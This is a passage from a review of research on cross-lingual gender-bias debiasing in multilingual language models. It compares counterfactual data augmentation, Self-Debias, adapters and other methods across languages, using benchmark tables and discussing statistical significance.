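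This is a lot to infer from four languages, which differ in many other ways. The languages also rank in the same order for dropout, which involves no gender swaps, so the advantage of Dutch probably comes partly from the extra training itself. For gender alone, CDA worked slightly better with French text than with Dutch. The average distance from 50, calculated from the gender table, is 3.0 for French text and 4.1 for Dutch, compared with 4.7 before debiasing and 5.1 for English text.

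#### Samples of 40 pairs

All of these scores come from small samples. For each kind of bias, Reusens and colleagues drew three random samples of 40 sentence pairs and averaged the results. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, reused the samples and calculated that a score on 40 pairs must exceed 62.5% to differ significantly from 50%. An average over three samples is more precise, so its threshold would be lower, at about 57.5% if the samples had no pairs in common.

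By that standard, only two of the 20 scores in the gender table show significant bias: German before debiasing and French after training on English. Changes in score are somewhat more reliable than single scores because each column uses the same pairs, but a shift of two or three points still means only a few of the 120 answers changed. The data can support a claim that English text reduced measured gender bias in German, but they can't establish which of the four languages is best to train on.

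### Adapters trained on five languages

Liang and colleagues used Wikipedia text in English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, averaging 26.8 million tokens per language. They translated the list of word pairs rather than finished sentences, then swapped the words in each language's own Wikipedia. This keeps local subject matter in the training text but risks the grammatical errors that plain swaps cause in languages such as Spanish and German.

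They trained mBERT and XLM-R on the combined text by updating all the weights, training adapters, or using prompt tuning or prefix tuning, which both train a small number of added vectors. They then applied Self-Debias, the prompt-based method that needs no training, with its prompt translated into each language.

The table gives the distance from 50 on the gender items of their translated CrowS-Pairs. The last four rows combine the five-language text with the translated prompts:

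| Method | mBERT: German | mBERT: Chinese | mBERT: Spanish | mBERT: Japanese | mBERT: average | XLM-R: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 8.48 | 2.50 | 4.26 | 3.58 | 4.71 | 6.96 |
| "Monolingual" CDA | 12.73 | 0.83 | 22.81 | 3.49 | 9.97 | 3.20 |
| "Monolingual" Self-Debias | 8.46 | 5.83 | 2.92 | 6.04 | 5.81 | 3.85 |
| Five-language CDA alone | 10.61 | 2.71 | 3.78 | 2.31 | 4.85 | 4.73 |
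| Translated prompts alone | 0.83 | 3.33 | 2.98 | 3.43 | 2.64 | 4.59 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5.06 | 4.17 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 2.66 | 2.49 |
| Adapters | 11.88 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 2.73 | 3.85 | 2.02 |
| Prompt tuning | 3.38 | 2.50 | 2.41 | 0.69 | 2.24 | 5.70 |
| Prefix tuning | 2.59 | 1.67 | 0.77 | 7.23 | 3.06 | 4.58 |

In mBERT, the gap between adapters and full fine-tuning comes entirely from German. Averaged over the other three languages, the adapter version scored 1.2 and the fully fine-tuned one 1.9.

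It is doubtful that the adapters contributed to mBERT's improvement. The translated prompts alone gave an average of 2.64, better than the prompts and adapters together and the same as the prompts with full fine-tuning. Gender-swapped text without the prompts gave 4.85, slightly worse than no debiasing. In XLM-R the combination did help. Adapters with both the text and the prompts scored 2.02, compared with 4.73 for the text alone and 4.59 for the prompts alone.

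The effect of adapters without the prompts remains unknown, because even the row for five-language CDA alone doesn't isolate it. Liang and colleagues don't specify how they trained the model for that row, but it probably averages the four training methods. Unlike the other scores, its Chinese scores, 2.71 for mBERT and 3.96 for XLM-R, are not multiples of 0.83, but they fit an average of four such multiples.

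#### The "monolingual" baseline

Liang and colleagues conclude that multilingual debiasing beats monolingual debiasing, but they never name the language of the monolingual baselines. It was probably English, because they present their method as an extension of CDA and Self-Debias from English to four more languages and describe translating an English word list and prompt. The baselines could instead have been separate models for each target language, but the paper doesn't mention any.

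If the baseline was English, the "monolingual" CDA row tests zero-shot transfer. The transfer failed in mBERT, where the average distance doubled, mainly because of Spanish, but succeeded in XLM-R, where the distance fell by more than half. In XLM-R, English CDA also did better than five-language CDA (3.20 against 4.73), and English prompts did better than translated ones (3.85 against 4.59). The conclusion that multilingual methods are better therefore holds for mBERT, but only for certain combinations of text and prompts in XLM-R.

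#### A different ranking on MBE

Liang and colleagues also tested the models with MBE. The methods that train few weights did better than full fine-tuning in every language except Japanese for mBERT and every language except German for XLM-R. On CrowS-Pairs, full fine-tuning of mBERT had a better average than adapters. They present the MBE results as charts and discuss adapters, prompt tuning and prefix tuning together, so it is less clear how adapters did on their own.

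XLM-R was already close to neutral on MBE, and several methods worsened its score, particularly in Spanish and Japanese. MBE doesn't test for stereotypes, so a method can improve one score without improving the other. The different rankings are another reason not to use this single-seed experiment to choose between adapters and full fine-tuning.

### What English-only training costs in larger models

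None of the experiments on choosing a training language checked how well the encoders still handled each language after debiasing. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández checked this for text-generating models in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*. They trained four models, each with 8 or 9 billion weights, on English data and tested them in up to 20 languages. Their method, QLoRA, trains small additions to a frozen model, as adapters do.

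The Panda training set has about 95,000 sentences in which people changed a reference to gender, race or age, much as in CDA. Training on it reduced bias outside English in nearly all cases on three benchmarks. For Llama 3.1, the StereoSet gender score improved in all six languages tested. But the models became much worse at answering questions, repeated themselves more, and more often replied in a different language from the prompt.

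The second set, BiasDPO, has 1,100 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Only the two Aya models, which were designed to be multilingual, became less biased on all the benchmarks after training on these pairs. Their text became less fluent but more varied. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that whenever debiasing transferred, at least one measure of language ability got worse. Freezing the original weights did not prevent this.

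They report that the amount of pretraining data in a language helps predict how well the effects transfer, but the evidence is much stronger for toxicity, meaning insults and other abusive language, than for bias. They estimated the amount from each language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Languages with a larger share tended to show larger reductions in toxicity in all the models except the two Aya ones, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.60 in size. For bias on CrowS-Pairs, three versions of Aya and Llama showed a moderate correlation in the same direction, and two versions of Gemma showed a correlation in the opposite direction. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, and the test covered only eight languages besides English.

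Debiasing transferred less well to Maltese and Catalan on CrowS-Pairs, which fits the expected pattern, but Spanish also improved little despite having plenty of data. On another benchmark, made up of questions about stereotypes, bias fell more in Dutch and Turkish than in English. The size of a language's Wikipedia is therefore not a reliable way to predict an adapter's effect in that language. Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend debiasing in the language of use, particularly for languages with little pretraining data.

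Better alignment between languages might also improve transfer. Peng and colleagues found that English SentenceDebias had almost no effect on French, German and Dutch in Aya Expanse, one of the models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested. They then trained a separate network on translated TED talks to place sentences with the same meaning close together, whatever their language, and removed the bias direction there:

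| Language | Aya Expanse | SentenceDebias, original vectors | SentenceDebias, aligned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.17 | 11.39 | 10.00 |
| French | 16.94 | 16.11 | 9.44 |
| German | 11.39 | 11.67 | 6.94 |
| Dutch | 16.10 | 16.11 | 7.78 |

These are distances from 50, averaged over gender, race and religion. The added network compresses each sentence vector to 128 numbers and then rebuilds it, which could itself weaken the model's preferences. The main comparison doesn't include a version that compresses without debiasing, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to the bias direction.

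### Where the studies agree and conflict

In the two studies that fine-tuned all of XLM-R and measured bias in English as well as other languages, training on English alone reduced bias most in English. For the Indian languages, adding the target language worked better than training on English alone with both encoders. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports a similar advantage outside gender bias, in text classification. Models trained on counterfactuals (examples edited to change the correct label) in several languages were more accurate than models trained on English counterfactuals, particularly in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

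The best training language need not be English or the target language. *Dual Debiasing* (2025), which describes a method that edits a model's weights directly, reports that German prompts reduced stereotypes most in both German and Czech. Prompts in the target language worked best on a separate measure, which the paper calls representational bias. The best choice may therefore depend on which aspect of gender bias a developer wants to change.

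The results for German in mBERT conflict. After CDA with English text, the distance from 50 fell from 10.9 to 3.3 in Reusens and colleagues' experiment. It rose from 8.5 to 12.7 in Liang and colleagues' experiment, assuming that their baseline used English. Reusens and colleagues translated their pairs by hand and averaged three training runs, while Liang and colleagues used machine translation and a single run. Overcorrection could also explain the conflict. Liang and colleagues report only the distance from 50, so 12.7 could mean a score of 62.7, with more stereotyping than before, or 37.3, with a strong preference for the less stereotyped sentence. Their German result for adapters is ambiguous in the same way, and the raw percentages would show whether each score is above or below 50.

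Results differ most sharply for Self-Debias. Translated prompts nearly halved mBERT's CrowS-Pairs distance in the study by Liang and colleagues, but in the Indian languages they raised its average DisCo score from 0.81 to 0.88, and English prompts raised it to 0.91. The method works only if the model can process the prompt well enough to respond to it, and mBERT was trained on far more German and Japanese text than Punjabi or Gujarati. The studies also used different tests, and neither ran both tests in the same languages, so the disagreement could come from either the training data or the tests.

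None of these studies trained adapters on the target language alone, or compared adapters trained on English, target-language and mixed text under the same conditions.
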